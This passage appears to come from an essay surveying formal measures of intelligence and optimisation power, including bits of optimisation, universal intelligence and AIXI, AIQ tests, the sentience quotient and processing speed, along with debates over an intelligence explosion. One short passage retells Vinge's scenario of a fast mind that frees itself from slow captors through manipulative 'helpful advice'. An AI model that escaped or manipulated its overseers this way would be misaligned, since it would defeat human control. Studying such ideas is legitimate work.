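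Without convex-linearity, half of a change can score less than half as much as the whole change. Suppose an agent wins a game half the time under the baseline, and an action raises its chance of winning to 75 per cent. That action scores 0.21 bits. If the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to take the action, its chance of winning is 62.5 per cent, which scores only 0.05 bits. So we can no longer give each outcome a score and average the scores. To score a game that Deep Blue has won, we would need to know how likely it was to win, whereas with the original measure we needed only the result and the baseline.

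### Growth in expected utility

An earlier proposal gave up invariance under translation. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Alex Altair looked for a measure with the same sign as the change in an agent's expected utility. He also wanted a constant positive score to mean exponential growth. The plain rate of change fails this second test, because a constant rate gives a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth but gets the sign wrong when expected utility is negative. So Altair tentatively settled on:

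optimisation power = rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

The vertical bars mean we ignore any minus sign. Altair found them ad hoc, and he was also uneasy that the score becomes infinite as expected utility passes through zero.

For a single action, we can divide the gain in expected utility by the size of the baseline value. The bold plan then scores 14.25 ÷ 25.75, or 0.55. If we subtract 25 from all four utilities, which changes none of the agent's preferences, the same plan scores 19.

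Altair argued in defence that optimisers may have a natural zero after all, because an optimiser without any resources can't do anything, or even exist. An AI needs hardware and energy, for example, and evolution needed certain chemicals. A reader answered that he was confusing how good the world is with the resources available for improving it. The reader seems right. A woman who gives her whole fortune to the cause she cares about most may have almost nothing left to optimise with, even though the world is now much closer to what she wants.

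He linked a constant score to exponential growth because he thought optimisers naturally improve themselves and so get better and better returns. The same reader thought that exponential growth should come from *increasing* optimisation power, and that constant power should produce something slower. On Altair's definition, a machine whose expected utility doubles every year has the same power throughout, however capable it becomes. Its score is a growth rate, so we can't use it to explain why the growth is happening or predict whether it will continue. A later post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, calls the attempt promising but inconclusive.

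### Optimisation without utilities

Altair later dropped utilities from his definition. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), he says optimisation happens when a system's state moves up an ordering over time, and that the ordering is "emphatically not a utility function". A ball rolling to the bottom of a crater is optimising in this sense, and so is natural selection, though neither involves weighing how much better one state is than another.

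Altair accepts that agents need utilities to choose between gambles. In his example, with five states ranked from A (worst) to E (best), an agent must choose between a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, or a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. But he thinks the ordering and a baseline are enough to measure how far a system has moved. He scores each state in Yudkowsky's bits and subtracts the starting state's score from the final state's. On the board of 20 switches with an even baseline, going from 10 switches on to 18 scores 11.5 bits, and a board that stays the same scores zero.

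The baseline is essential. *Order-theoretic optimization* points out that we can use an ordering to see that two systems are both moving upwards, but we typically also need a probability measure or a utility function to say which is optimising more strongly.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues that values matter again once results are uncertain. If the five states are equally likely under the baseline, Altair's first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39, so the second scores higher. But this comparison uses bits as a utility function. It counts the step from D to E as exactly one bit, because E is half as likely as "D or better", even if the agent hardly cares which of the two it gets.

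Even without chance, we have to decide when to measure. One system might reach the best state and then slide back, while another stays in the second-best state for years. With only an ordering, we can compare their best, worst or final states, but we can't average over time. In a comment quoted in the post, Altair answers that only the later state counts, and that it includes an agent's memory of earlier successes.

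For a ball in a crater, this may be all there is to measure. But a machine that designs other machines can't be sure how a design will turn out, so any measure of how well it chooses has to account for how much better a good design would be.

### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

None of these measures distinguishes a solution that took an afternoon from an equally good one that took a billion years. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation partly for this reason. According to a later summary of his October 2008 essay *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into making the system.

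People cross domains more easily than animals or chess programs do. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Kasparov could have stopped Deep Blue by knocking the computer off the table, which the program had no way to model. Yudkowsky considers success in every possible universe impossible and doesn't require it. He also doesn't explain how to count domains, which seems to require deciding, for instance, whether chess and draughts are one or two.

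Yudkowsky includes efficiency in his measure of intelligence mainly because of natural selection, which works across many domains but does so by trying things out in living creatures. He thinks that human engineers with the same 3.85 billion years, and a chance to run 10⁴⁴ experiments, would produce things overwhelmingly superior to biology. He therefore counts the use of computing power against a system, whereas people who measure intelligence by hardware count it in the system's favour.

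The two ways of dividing can give conflicting results. A pocket calculator uses almost no energy, but its abilities come from the work of generations of mathematicians and engineers. Nobody had to design natural selection, though it uses enormous resources.

### Forty bits and eighty bits

Hanson immediately objected that dividing by resources makes little sense. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that it was "a very naive method" and gave an example where it fails. Two minds work on the same kind of problem with the same utility function. One gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and the other gets 80 bits from two trillion.

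| | First mind | Second mind |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | 40 bits | 80 bits |
| Operations used | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |
| Bits per trillion operations | 40 | 40 |
| Tries a random search would need | about 10¹² | about 10²⁴ |

The ratios are equal, but Yudkowsky thinks the second mind is probably much better designed. The last row shows why, assuming that a random try takes one operation. The first mind did hardly better than guessing, while each operation the second mind used did the work of about 600 billion random tries.

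Dividing bits by tries even gives the same method different scores depending on how long it runs. A random search gets about one bit from two tries, or half a bit per try. After a million tries it has about 20 bits, or 0.00002 bits per try. Its "efficiency" has fallen by a factor of about 25,000, although the method is still blind guessing.

Subtracting works better. A random search with a trillion tries would get 39.9 bits, so the first mind is only 0.1 bits ahead. With two trillion tries it would get 40.9, so the second mind is 39 bits ahead. But a high score can reflect an easy problem as much as a good mind. Suppose 80 switches have one correct setting, and a tester reports how many are right. A simple program can flip each switch in turn and keep the change if the number goes up. It finds the answer within 81 tries and scores 80 bits, about 74 more than a random search would get from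 the same number of tries, which puts it ahead of both minds.

Yudkowsky knows that some spaces are easier to search than others, and accounts for this by asking how hard it is to find a program that searches a given space well. That difficulty also depends on who is looking. On a smooth slope, natural selection moves downhill in small steps, while a person can use calculus to jump most of the way. He doubts that either method shows how easy the slope "really" is.

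### Hanson's production functions

Hanson wanted to replace the ratio with a production function, which gives the output of a process for every combination of inputs. A bakery's output depends on its ovens, bakers and flour. A second oven may nearly double the loaves if the bakers have time to use it, but add nothing if they don't. Dividing the loaves by "total resources" hides this. A production function shows how much output would rise if we added a little of one input and kept the others fixed. For minds, the inputs might include computing time, memory and data. Hanson admitted that it would be hard to group so many different tasks and inputs sensibly, and harder still to say which of a system's features count as its intelligence. He thought that was difficult enough even for people, whose IQ researchers have studied for decades.

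Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was dividing too, since the effect of adding a little of one input is extra output divided by extra input. He also doubted that what minds produce can be counted like physical goods. Two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one. If a writer draws on a thousand memories for one essay, it isn't clear how much of any resource she has used. Economists can add up unlike goods by their market prices, but those prices depend on people first judging what things are worth, and they are unreliable when investors are foolish. Nor can we use market prices to measure how intelligent the market economy itself is.

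A mind might assign its own relative values to resources. Yudkowsky cites Steve Omohundro's principle that a well-designed AI would divide its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another never raises its expected utility. Expected utility would then give the AI a common unit for valuing those resources. Its designers could use that unit to compare the programs inside it, but it wouldn't help anyone judge the AI from outside. If we saw that a mind would give up two units of processor time for one unit of memory, we still wouldn't know whether memory is twice as valuable or whether the mind is half as good at using its processor.

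By the end of the exchange, Yudkowsky had conceded that comparing performance with the same resources gives an ordering but not a quantity, and that he "might have to be content with a partial ordering among intelligences". Hanson's approach also gives only a partial ordering. Suppose one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and 50 from two trillion, and another gets 30 and 80. The first does better on the smaller budget and the second on the larger, so they can't be ranked until someone fixes the budget. A mind that got 45 and 85 would rank above both on either budget. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed the same problem in his original example, which doesn't specify what each mind would do with the other's number of operations.

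Taking resources into account also makes it harder to forecast self-improvement. Suppose a machine rents a thousand times as much computing power and runs the same program on it. It is no more efficient than before, and by Yudkowsky's ratio it may be less so, but it can now test many more designs for its successor. If it searches at random, it gains about ten bits from the extra computing power, however much it had to begin with. A program that understands the problem might gain far more, or nothing if it had already found the best design. To predict the gain, we would need to know how the program's results change with computing power, which we can't learn from its score at a single level.

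## Average performance over all environments

An agent's optimisation power, measured in bits, depends on its goal, so a capable machine with a modest goal gets a low score. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid this by giving every agent the same goal and the same tasks. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula and called the resulting number universal intelligence.

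### The formula, term by term

The agent and its environment take turns. In each round the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for what earns reward, so almost any task can be set up this way. Legg and Hutter use rewards to convey the task because an examiner can't explain it to a dog, or to a machine that doesn't understand language. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

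An agent's result in one environment is its expected total reward, V. To add up rewards, we have to decide how much early ones count compared with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to about 900. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these give most of their reward early and others late, so how much it matters to learn quickly depends on the environment.

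They include every environment that a computer program can simulate, even if it involves chance. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have the same weight. (Even for finite sets, equal weights can give every agent the same score, a result of the kind called a no-free-lunch theorem.) Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string has no program much shorter than itself. An environment's weight is 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. The formula is then:

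universal intelligence = the sum of 2⁻ᴷ × V over all computable environments

The weights add up to no more than 1, and so does the score.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that we should choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want agents that reason like the people who answer 10 to do better on average, so simple environments must count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favours the wide range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

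The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does Deep Blue, because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. A program that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher than both. It still fails in an environment that rewards the agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, so a program that remembers its previous action does better. An agent that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, it gives up the small reward for resting at the bottom so that it can climb up and collect a larger one on the way down. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank. They suggest that people may not score very far above some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

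### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from its definition. AIXI starts by assigning every computable environment a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. As observations and rewards come in, it gives more weight to the environments that predicted them. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the environments. AIXI maximises the score because it starts with the same weights that the score uses.

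An agent can have the highest average performance over all environments without being the best in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. Google's car would be safer because it starts with knowledge of roads, though it would do worse than AIXI at tasks unrelated to driving.

Neither the score nor AIXI is computable. We may keep finding shorter programs for an environment, but to be sure of its K, we would have to rule out every program shorter than the best we have found. Some of these programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. The score requires K for infinitely many environments, and AIXI also has to plan for an endless future. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that no program can even make a series of guesses that always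 settles on AIXI's choice. Such a program does exist for an agent whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose that there are only two environments, a number game and a maze. Agent A earns 0.6 in the number game and 0.9 in the maze. Agent B earns 0.7 and 0.1. If the shortest program for the number game has 3 bits and the shortest for the maze has 5, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32:

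A: 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.103

B: 0.7/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.091

Program lengths depend on the programming language or, in the theory, on the reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. On another machine the number game might take 2 bits and the maze 6. The weights are then 1/4 and 1/64, and B leads by 0.177 to 0.164, although both agents behave as before. A scores 0.8 more than B in the maze, and B scores 0.1 more than A in the number game. B therefore wins overall whenever the number game's program is more than three bits shorter than the maze's, because the number game then has more than eight times the maze's weight.

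A theorem limits how much K can change between machines. Any reference machine can run another's programs if it first gets a translator, so K rises by at most the translator's length. Ten extra bits hardly matter when we measure the complexity of a long string, but they can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter concede that using a different machine can change how agents rank.

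### What the 2015 result proves

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already shown that the measure is biased unless we restrict the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how severe the bias can be. They prove that:

- For any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as we like. This includes an agent that never does anything.
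- For any AIXI, there is a machine on which it scores as close to zero as we like, while the best agent scores nearly 1.
- Whatever machine we use for scoring, an AIXI built for some other machine scores almost as low as any agent can.

The proof of the second result uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and full reward forever after any other first action. It then uses a machine that gives this environment almost all the weight.

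The other two rely on what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that is normal as long as the agent follows the rule but gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. An AIXI that starts out almost certain it is in this environment will follow the rule unless it expects very little reward from doing so, and so it never learns whether the punishment is real. On the machine that produces this prior, AIXI still has the highest score. But if the rule is "do nothing", AIXI does nothing for a very long time, so an agent that always does nothing scores almost as high.

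They also prove that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first one's action and punishes the second's. We can rank either agent first by giving enough weight to such an environment. Even Good's ultraintelligent machine would do worse than people in an environment that rewards only human mistakes. Universal intelligence therefore never gives a dominating system the lower score, but only because no system dominates another.

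These proofs show that bad machines exist, not that an ordinary choice of machine gives absurd rankings. Legg and Hutter recommend a simple reference machine, and expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily machines can simulate each other, but his calculation has no stable solution. We could require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but then we would have to choose the standard. This requirement would also give little protection against bad machines. If a dogmatic AIXI follows its rule whenever it expects an average reward above 0.001, its machine needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs.

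Another defence is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score well on any machine, but the choice of machine would still affect the scores of more limited agents. So the defences work best for agents near the top of the scale. They help less with comparing systems like A and B, which have different strengths, and most comparisons people want to make are of this sort.

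### A test built from random programs

Legg and Veness tested whether a simple machine would give sensible results in practice. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), replaces the infinite sum with a random sample of environments. They create each environment by generating a random program one symbol at a time until it ends. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so an agent's AIQ can be its average reward over the sample, without calculating K.

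The programs are written in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Legg and Veness added a ninth for random choices. Rewards run from −100 to 100. The first bit of each program determines whether the signs of its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero. Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples for most agents.

In tests of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in the expected order. The random agent came last, just behind an agent that tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning which action brings the most reward in each situation, did better. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI, came first. In shorter tests MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order.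 The ranking therefore depends on the length of the test, even with the machine fixed.

Legg and Veness also changed details of the machine, such as the number of tape symbols, and got much the same results. They find this encouraging because BF was the first machine they tried, but they admit this is only one data point. They expect a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour those good with logical rules.

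### Computing time

The original measure ignores how long the agent takes to think, since the environment waits for its next action. Legg and Hutter call it "either superfluous, or wrong" to include limits on resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They would also give full credit to an impossibly large table of ready-made answers. But Yudkowsky makes efficiency part of his definition. The original measure also ignores the environment's response time, which can be enormous even if the environment's program is short.

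In a practical test, both the agent and the environment take time to run, but AIQ limits only the environment. Legg and Veness discard any environment program that needs more than 1,000 steps of computation in a single round, and about 90 per cent of programs stay within the limit. The agent has no time limit. MC-AIXI needed far more computation than the other agents and lost no points for it. When Legg and Veness had it simulate more possible futures before each action, its AIQ consistently rose. A faster computer could therefore raise its score without any change to its program.

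In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) define an environment's complexity as the length of its program plus the logarithm of its longest response time, so a short program that responds slowly no longer counts as simple. They propose four tests, two of which also account for the examinee's speed. They aim for an "anytime" test, which an examiner could give to any animal or machine, slow or fast, and stop at any moment. The test adapts to the examinee's level, and the score becomes more accurate the longer it runs.

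They also found that many environments are useless for testing. Some give the same reward whatever the agent does, and others contain dead ends where its actions no longer matter. So they use only environments in which, at every point, the agent's next few actions can still affect its total reward. Draughts doesn't qualify, because a player can reach a position where every move loses. It would qualify if players earned points for lasting longer.

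Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also worry about the heavy weight on simple environments. By their estimate, the 16 or so simplest environments have about 95 per cent of the weight, so a genius who was clumsy at simple things would score badly. In harder environments, a very intelligent agent may score no better than chance if it doesn't have enough rounds to work out what is going on. They imagine plotting each agent's reward against the complexity of the environment, and find the curve hard to summarise in a single number. In their illustration, four agents rank 4, 2, 1, 3 when simple environments count most, but for extremely complex environments agents 1, 3 and 4 tie and agent 2 comes last.

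### Levels instead of averages

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed to stop averaging. He objected that universal intelligence gives the least weight to the hardest environments and counts rewards from the first round, before an agent has had time to learn. He used a game in which the agent tries to predict the next bit, 0 or 1, and an opponent tries to produce the bit the agent doesn't expect. The agent beats an opponent if, from some point on, it predicts every bit correctly.

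In Hibbard's measure, each level contains all the opponents that stay within a certain limit on computing time, and the limit rises from level to level. An agent's intelligence is the highest level at which it can beat every opponent. Hibbard doesn't penalise agents for using more computing power, and they need more of it to reach higher levels.

He also describes a version for machines with a limited number of internal states, where level *m* contains every opponent with at most *m* states. One agent that masters this level simulates all these opponents, rules out each one that wrongly predicts the real opponent's output, and copies the first one left. Because the level has finitely many opponents, the agent eventually predicts the real one without error. Reversing the agent's output turns it into an opponent that beats every agent with at most *m* states. The scale therefore has no highest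 level, although every machine has a finite level.

The agent's full score in this version is a pair (*m*, *t*), where *t* is the number of rounds it needs to master level *m*. A higher *m* and a lower *t* are both better. Hibbard ranks agents by *m* first and uses *t* to rank agents at the same level, which gives a total order.

Hibbard's levels are only an ordinal scale. Their time limits come from a list of mathematical functions, and a different list would move the boundaries between levels. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the idea of ranking agents by the growth rate of their defeated opponents' computing time from his "somewhat arbitrary" way of measuring that growth. An agent that loses to one opponent at level 1 also scores zero, even if it beats every other opponent in the first thousand levels.

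### A ceiling on intelligence

No agent can score higher than AIXI, so universal intelligence has an upper limit, which is below 1 because some environments never give any reward. No computable agent can reach this limit, but Leike and Hutter show that one can come as close as we like by memorising enough of AIXI's first moves. The lowest score belongs to a variant of AIXI that tries to minimise its reward, though it understands its environments just as well as AIXI does.

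At first sight, this rules out an intelligence explosion. Hutter compares a world where agents only play noughts and crosses with one where they only play chess. Agents in the first world can easily learn to play perfectly, after which they can't improve. Perfect chess also exists, but finding it takes far more computing power than anyone has, so chess programs can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter thinks our world is closer to the second, though much richer than chess. He notes that we could stretch the scale to put the limit at infinity, but doubts that this would make the approach to it a real explosion.

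An intelligence explosion could still happen below the ceiling if machines went quickly from human level to near AIXI's level. How dramatic that would be depends on how far humans are below the ceiling. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top but can't rule it out.

Abilities might also grow explosively while the score hardly changes. Equal gains in universal intelligence are equal gains in weighted average reward, so its intervals are meaningful in that sense. But an agent that masters an environment with a complexity of 10 bits gains at most about 0.001, and a 30-bit environment adds at most a billionth. A realistic model of an engineering laboratory would probably need a program much longer than 30 bits. An agent that already did well in simple environments could therefore go from useless to brilliant at designing computers while its score barely rose. Hutter suggests that among agents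 close to AIXI, a tiny lead could decide which of them survive, just as split seconds decide races.

The score also doesn't determine how fast an agent can improve itself. No agent can score higher than AIXI, so an agent's score limits how much it could still gain, but not how quickly. The formula also treats the agent as a fixed rule for choosing actions. The agent can learn from experience, but its actions can't change the rule, so the score doesn't measure whether it could design a better version of itself.

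Hutter argues that once agents reach the ceiling of intelligence, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have. If humans were already close to that ceiling, we could record a society of such machines and follow what happened by playing the recording in slow motion.

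## Processing speed as a measure of intelligence

Universal intelligence does not depend on how fast an agent thinks, but many people who forecast the future of AI have used speed as a measure of progress. Speed is attractive because engineers can measure it, it has grown for decades, and it has a true zero, so "a thousand times faster" is meaningful. Forecasters can take a growth rate from Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years.

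### Bits per second per kilogram

Robert Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, an article on how extraterrestrials might think, proposed a scale for every intelligent thing in the universe. His sentience quotient (SQ) starts with the number of bits per second that a brain processes, I, and divides it by the brain's mass in kilograms, M. Because the results cover an enormous range, he takes the logarithm:

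SQ = log₁₀(I ÷ M)

Each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. Freitas divides by mass because a lighter brain is less constrained by physical limits, such as the time signals take to cross it and the heat it must shed.

He estimates that a human neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes at least 1,000 bits per second. That gives 10¹³ bits per second per kilogram, so people score +13. The bottom of the scale is an imagined neuron as heavy as the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. The top comes from a limit that quantum mechanics seems to place on how fast matter can process information.

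| System | SQ |
|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | +50 |
| Hypothetical computer made of superconducting switches | +23 |
| Human | +13 |
| Cray I supercomputer | about +9 |
| Apple II home computer | +5 |
| Venus flytrap | about +1 |
| Most plants | about −2 |
| Theoretical minimum | −70 |

Adding more animals to the table makes its order look less sensible. Freitas found that everything with neurons, from insects to mammals, scores within a few points of humans, and a honeybee scores about the same as a person. This is because SQ is a ratio, like density, so one neuron in a laboratory dish has the same SQ as the whole brain it came from. The ratio also doesn't depend on what the bits are for. A ten-gram chip that only copies 10¹² bits per second from one place to another scores +14.

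Freitas knew about this problem. He presented SQ as a limit on potential, and warned that a badly programmed or very small brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid". But he also suggested that beings whose SQs differ by ten points or more can't exchange very meaningful messages, which would explain why we can't discuss Shakespeare with trees. Communication can also fail across a much smaller gap, since we can't discuss Shakespeare with honeybees, whose SQ differs from ours by at most a few points.

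The score also depends on which mass we divide by. In his earlier book *Xenology* (1979), Freitas gave humans an SQ of about 10, because he divided by the mass of the whole body and assumed that much of the brain's activity is redundant. The three-point difference from his later figure is a factor of a thousand, and it comes entirely from how he calculated the score. Although the intervals on the scale have an exact physical meaning, they measure only hardware.

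### Resources as costs

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Combining these into one number would require deciding how to weight them, for example how many cycles per second should count as much as a gigabyte of memory.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole idea, which reminded him of a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra that people who count lines of code should regard them as "spent", not "produced". By the same reasoning, memory and processing power are resources that a mind uses, so if two programs do the same job, the one that needs less hardware is better.

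When two programs do the same job, the one that needs less hardware is more efficient. But people who count hardware are usually comparing the same program on a small machine and on a big one, where it may succeed at jobs it used to fail. Power and efficiency are different properties. A lorry burns far more fuel per mile than a moped, but it has a more powerful engine. Similarly, if a program on a phone plays chess like a decent club player and a program that fills a warehouse plays like a grandmaster, the warehouse program is better at chess, even if it uses far more electricity.

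Ignoring time and resources isn't satisfactory either. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted that the best method would then usually be to try every possibility. Yudkowsky himself proposed dividing optimisation power by resources, but later conceded that this was naive.

### Speeding up the agent, the world or both

Hutter asks what is getting faster. Suppose a computer simulates a whole society, including its people and everything around them, and the owners move the simulation to a machine that runs twice as fast. An hour-long conversation between two inhabitants now takes half an hour of our time, but they still say the same words and feel an hour pass. Unless they can observe the outside world, which would seem to slow down, they can't notice the change. By any measure based on what they do, they are as intelligent as before.

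If only the world speeds up, the effect on the agent is the same as if the agent had slowed down. More happens between one of its actions and the next, so it has more information for each decision and less time to think about each piece. Hutter compares this to slow colleagues starting to reply faster, which would let you get more done and might well improve your decisions. He expects the benefit to have a limit, though, because an agent with fixed computing power can use only so much information.

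If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think between observations but gets less new information for each hour of thought, like a chess player who gets ten hours for each move while her opponent gets one. Hutter expects better decisions in this case too, again perhaps up to a limit. Most people have this case in mind when they imagine a fast machine among slow humans.

Doubling an agent's speed can change its decisions or leave them unchanged, depending on whether its surroundings speed up too. Speed is an awkward basis for measuring intelligence because the speed that matters is relative to the agent's surroundings.

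Hutter then asks whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both always give the same output for the same input. He leaves the question open. I think the answer depends on whether there is a deadline. Suppose both programs predict where a tidal wave will strike, one in ten minutes and the other in ten hours. Only the first can save anyone if the wave arrives in an hour, but geologists studying a wave from the last century could use either.

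Speed and intelligence are hard to separate in practice, because many programs give better answers when they have more computing power. Hutter points out that some of them eventually find the best possible answer in simple search and planning problems. In realistic learning problems, they tend to stop improving before they reach the best answer, even with more computing power.

### The fast-thinking dog

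The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Even such a mind could be formidable. Vinge asks readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own homes by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. A week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

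He used "strong superhumanity" to mean a different kind of mind, which he found harder to describe. To show that the difference matters, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight.

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) turned this into an argument against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Advocates often point to the speed of silicon, but Walsh argues that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. He accepts that faster computers have helped AI by letting programs learn faster and from more data. But human intelligence, he argues, also depends on years of experience and training, and he doubts that a higher clock speed can replace them.

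*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) responds to the claim that a dog that thought faster still couldn't play chess. Yampolskiy points out that nobody has tested this. He notes that most IQ tests have time limits, so anyone who thought faster would score higher. He adds that some animals have learned sign language and basic arithmetic, and that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play decent chess. He compares the dog to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that is too slow to recognise live speech but could do so if it ran faster.

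The timed tests show that speed matters once someone can answer the questions, but the dog can't answer them. The comparison with the processor has a similar weakness. A 286 can already run a speech-recognition program and lacks only the speed to finish before the conversation is over. Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about whether a dog's brain also lacks only speed.

The suggestion about training is better, but it requires speeding up more than the dog. If we speed up the dog a thousandfold and leave the trainer alone, each one-second command takes almost 17 minutes from the dog's point of view, and a year of lessons contains no more commands than before. To give the dog a thousand years of lessons in one year, we would have to speed up the trainer and the chessboard as well. Yampolskiy thinks only an experiment on an accurate digital copy of a dog could settle the question.

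Yudkowsky, who does expect an intelligence explosion, agrees with Walsh on this point. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he notes that a chimpanzee's skull has about a quarter the capacity of a human's, yet a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a human does in one. He thinks making minds faster, larger, more numerous or better designed brings different kinds of improvement, so we can't convert one into another at a fixed rate.

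The dog argument looks weaker if engineers can emulate a human brain on a computer, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out. A fast copy of a human chess player's brain would already have whatever the dog is missing.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Suppose a mind already has the right program. How much better does it get when it runs a thousand times faster? In a typical chess position, the player has about 35 legal moves. A program that considers every line of play must look at 35 positions to see one move ahead, 35² = 1,225 to see two moves ahead, counting each side's turn as a move, and about 1.8 billion to see six. A machine a thousand times faster can look further ahead by

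log 1,000 ÷ log 35 = 1.94 moves

That is roughly one more move for each side. Each further thousandfold speed-up also adds about two moves, however far ahead the program already searches. Real chess programs do better because they can skip many lines that can't affect the result. At its best, the standard way of doing this reduces the 35 options to the equivalent of about six, and a thousandfold speed-up then adds nearly four moves.

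A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy reports that chess programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, rose in nearly a straight line over more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. The programmers' methods also improved exponentially, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from speed. The post cites this linear progress from exponential inputs as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion will occur.

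But whether the progress was linear depends on the scale, as it did with the six machines whose scores we replaced with logarithms. A lead of 100 Elo points means an expected score of 64 per cent, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 200 points means odds of about 3.2 to 1, and 400 points means 10 to 1. Each equal step in rating multiplies the odds by the same factor, so if a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against any fixed opponent grow exponentially.

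A mind that does research faces another limit, because it has to wait for things. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for thinking and one for waiting while experiments run. If the researchers think a thousand times faster, the nine months shrink to less than seven hours, but the experiments still take a month. As a fraction of the original time, the project now takes

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1009

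so it goes 9.9 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make it more than ten times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent waiting | Overall speed-up when thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit with infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes that the researchers do the same experiments as before. With so much time to think, they would probably choose them more carefully, and might replace some with simulations. If they could do without half of the experiments, the project would go nearly 20 times faster. They might also run several experiments at once. How much this helps depends on how long experiments take in the field, which may be seconds for a programmer testing code or decades for a doctor studying a drug's effect on ageing.

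### Small gains with large effects

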